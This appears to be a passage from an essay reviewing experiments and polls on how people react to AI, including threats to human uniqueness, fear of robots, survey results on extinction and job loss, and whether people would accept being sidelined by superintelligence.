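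### Changing what counts as human

People can also respond to a rival by describing themselves differently. Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin began studying this at Stanford after noticing how defensive people sounded about AlphaGo's victories at Go. According to *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023), they listed 20 human attributes. People share ten of these with AI, such as using logic and language. The other ten seemed distinctively human, such as having a sense of humor, being moral and feeling love.

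About 800 people then read an article about either the AI revolution or the remarkable features of trees, and rated how essential various attributes were to being human. Those who read about AI gave the distinctively human attributes higher ratings. In another experiment, just hearing that AI was improving had the same effect. Santoro and Monin, who summarized the work for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, found the effect in four experiments with nearly 5,000 participants in all.

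Santoro and Monin think that people change their view of what makes humans special when their uniqueness is threatened. A simpler explanation is that an article about machines reminds people how humans differ from them, without necessarily frightening anyone, much as an article about fish might remind people that humans breathe air. Santoro and Monin also expected participants to downgrade the attributes that AI shares, such as logic, but participants didn't. They would have had an obvious motive to do so if they had been protecting their pride.

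Whatever the explanation, the attributes that people emphasized would be good ones to fall back on. A parent's love for their children matters even if other parents love theirs more. A humanity that valued itself for love and friendship would therefore lose less by being surpassed than one that valued itself for intelligence. But if people value an attribute because machines lack it, they will have to choose another when machines acquire it, and AI systems can already make some people laugh. Santoro and Monin gathered their data before ChatGPT became widely known, and they wonder whether people who now use such tools every day still feel threatened.

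Reactions to AI art are a plainer sign of defensiveness. *Defending humankind* (2023) reports that people assign less creative value to art when they think AI made it, and that the bias is stronger in those who believe only humans can be creative. The paper interprets this as people defending a shaken belief in human uniqueness. That may be right, but some of them may simply want art to come from someone who has lived and felt something, whether or not machines can paint.

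In *Authentic impediments*, Mays (2024) looked for what predicts fear of robots. A robot's traits made no significant difference. People's beliefs about robots, including whether robots threaten human identity, were among the strongest predictors. People who felt more in control of their lives were also more afraid, perhaps because they had more control to lose. These are correlations, so the fear may come first and lead people to believe that robots threaten human identity.

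### What polls ask about

Polls can reach more representative samples than most experiments, but their results depend heavily on which danger respondents are asked about. Pauketat and colleagues cite a survey in which 48% of American adults in 2023 agreed that AI is a likely cause of human extinction. In the survey's 2021 round, 51% thought AI might harm them personally, while 69% thought it might harm people in the United States. In June 2025, YouGov found that 43% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI could end the human race.

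In an August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 71% of Americans were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently, and 66% were concerned that people would replace relationships with AI companions. A job provides a wage as well as a way of being needed, so even the 71% figure doesn't measure how many people fear uselessness itself.

These answers don't show that more people fear being sidelined than fear dying, because the same person can give all of them and the questions differ in strength. Someone who sees only a small chance of extinction can still be concerned about it, but agreeing that AI is a *likely* cause is a much stronger claim. Nearly half of Americans agreed with that stronger claim, which suggests that some of them were expressing general unease.

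Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 American adults in June 2025. About 57% rated AI's risks to society as high, and Pew asked them to explain why in their own words. The most common kind of answer, which 27% of them gave, was that AI would weaken human skills or connections. Of all adults surveyed, 53% expected AI to make people worse at thinking creatively, and 16% expected it to make them better. For forming meaningful relationships, the figures were 50% and 5%.

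This is better evidence, because nobody prompted the 27% to mention human abilities. But weakening an ability differs from making it unnecessary. A man who relies on his phone for directions until he forgets how to find his way has lost a skill, while Lee Sedol lost none when AlphaGo beat him. Most of Pew's respondents seem to have feared something like the loss of a skill, which could happen even if humans still decided everything.

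Experts have voiced similar worries at greater length. For *Being Human in 2035*, a 2025 report from Elon University, Janna Anderson and Lee Rainie asked technology experts how AI would change people's native traits and abilities over the next ten years. Of the 301 who answered, 61% expected the change to be at least deep and meaningful. More of them expected harm than benefit for nine of the twelve traits, including empathy, individual agency and a sense of purpose, but they were more hopeful about curiosity, decision-making and creativity. Nearly 200 also wrote essays. The contributors were not a random sample of experts, let alone of the public. They wrote about human abilities because Elon had asked about them, so we can't infer from their silence about war how likely they think it is.

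Culture also affects how much control people want over AI. In *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (2024), Xiao Ge and colleagues compared what European American, African American and Chinese respondents wanted from an ideal AI. Chinese respondents thought it less important to control AI and more important to feel connected to it, and they were more open to AI that influences people. African Americans resembled the European Americans in some ways and the Chinese in others. The findings fit Bing Song's account of Chinese philosophers, but they don't show that those philosophers' ideas caused the difference, or that people who want a warmer relationship with the AI in their homes also want AI to govern the planet.

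A poll could better measure the fear of being sidelined by removing the danger. It could ask people whether they would let AI make all of humanity's major decisions if it were guaranteed to keep everyone safe and prosperous forever. Those who refused would either object to losing control or doubt the guarantee, so a good poll would also have to ask whether they believed it. It could then ask whether they would accept AIs in place of future humans if the AIs had better lives. The answers to that question would show whether successionism appeals to anyone outside circles like the New York symposium.

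### Learning that we are not alone

Research on extraterrestrial life separates the fear of losing uniqueness from the fear of facing a rival. In 2008, the theologian Ted Peters surveyed more than 1,300 religious and nonreligious people about the effects of scientists confirming that intelligent beings lived on another planet. Most believers didn't think their own faith would face a crisis. Nonreligious people were more likely than believers to expect a crisis for religion in general. If the believers predicted their own reactions correctly, nonreligious people had overestimated how much believers' faith depended on humans being unique.

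In *How Will We React to the Discovery of Extraterrestrial Life?* (2018), Jung Yul Kwon and colleagues asked 501 people to imagine an announcement that scientists had found microbes from beyond Earth, and to write about how they and humanity would react. Another 256 people read a newspaper story about either possible fossils of microbes in a Martian meteorite or synthetic life that scientists had made in a laboratory. People in both studies used more positive than negative words, and in the second study the difference was larger for the Martian fossils than for the synthetic life. One experiment is weak evidence, but people may find it easier to welcome new life that scientists discover than new life that scientists make.

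These results suggest that many people could learn that life or intelligence isn't unique to Earth without much distress. But they are of little use for predicting how people would react to superintelligence. A fossil microbe can't do anyone's job, and an alien civilization a thousand light-years away would leave humans running the Earth. If that civilization were more intelligent than us, we would lose rank, but we would be as needed and have as much control here as before. Peters's respondents might well have answered differently if the aliens had been about to land and take over the government. The studies therefore don't show that people would accept losing more than their uniqueness.

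### From a video to a superintelligence

Most of these experiments lasted only minutes and concerned machines that were imaginary or far less capable than described. A participant who rates a threat at 5 out of 7 faces no consequences for her answer. Her rating may depend on which films she has seen, and may tell us little about how she would act if a superintelligence were taking over her city.

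Reactions might not change in a steady direction as machines improve. In 2025 the psychology news site PsyPost described experiments in which participants saw an emotional, dancing robot. Seeing it led them to regard other people as less human when the robot's other abilities were about as good as a human's, but as more human when its abilities were far beyond any human's. The suggested explanation is that people group humans with a similar machine but contrast them with a very different one. If so, reactions to a superintelligence could be the opposite of reactions to robots near our level. This is consistent with the finding that an android which outperformed humans seemed especially threatening, because people can feel threatened by a machine and also think better of other people.

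People also often misjudge how they will feel after a loss. In a 1998 study by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and colleagues, university teachers waiting to hear whether they would get tenure, a permanent post, expected that a refusal would leave them much less happy for years. But former colleagues who had been refused in the past few years were about as happy as those who had succeeded. People who now dread losing humanity's central role might adapt too, though that wouldn't prove the loss harmless. The teachers could also look for posts elsewhere, whereas humanity, if safely sidelined, would have nowhere else to seek a central role.

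Polls of people today, who still have a central role, can't show how those most affected by a long period of sidelining would feel about it, because most of those people haven't been born. They would grow up without ever having had a central role, and might find that natural. Or they might read about our elections and unsolved problems and envy us.
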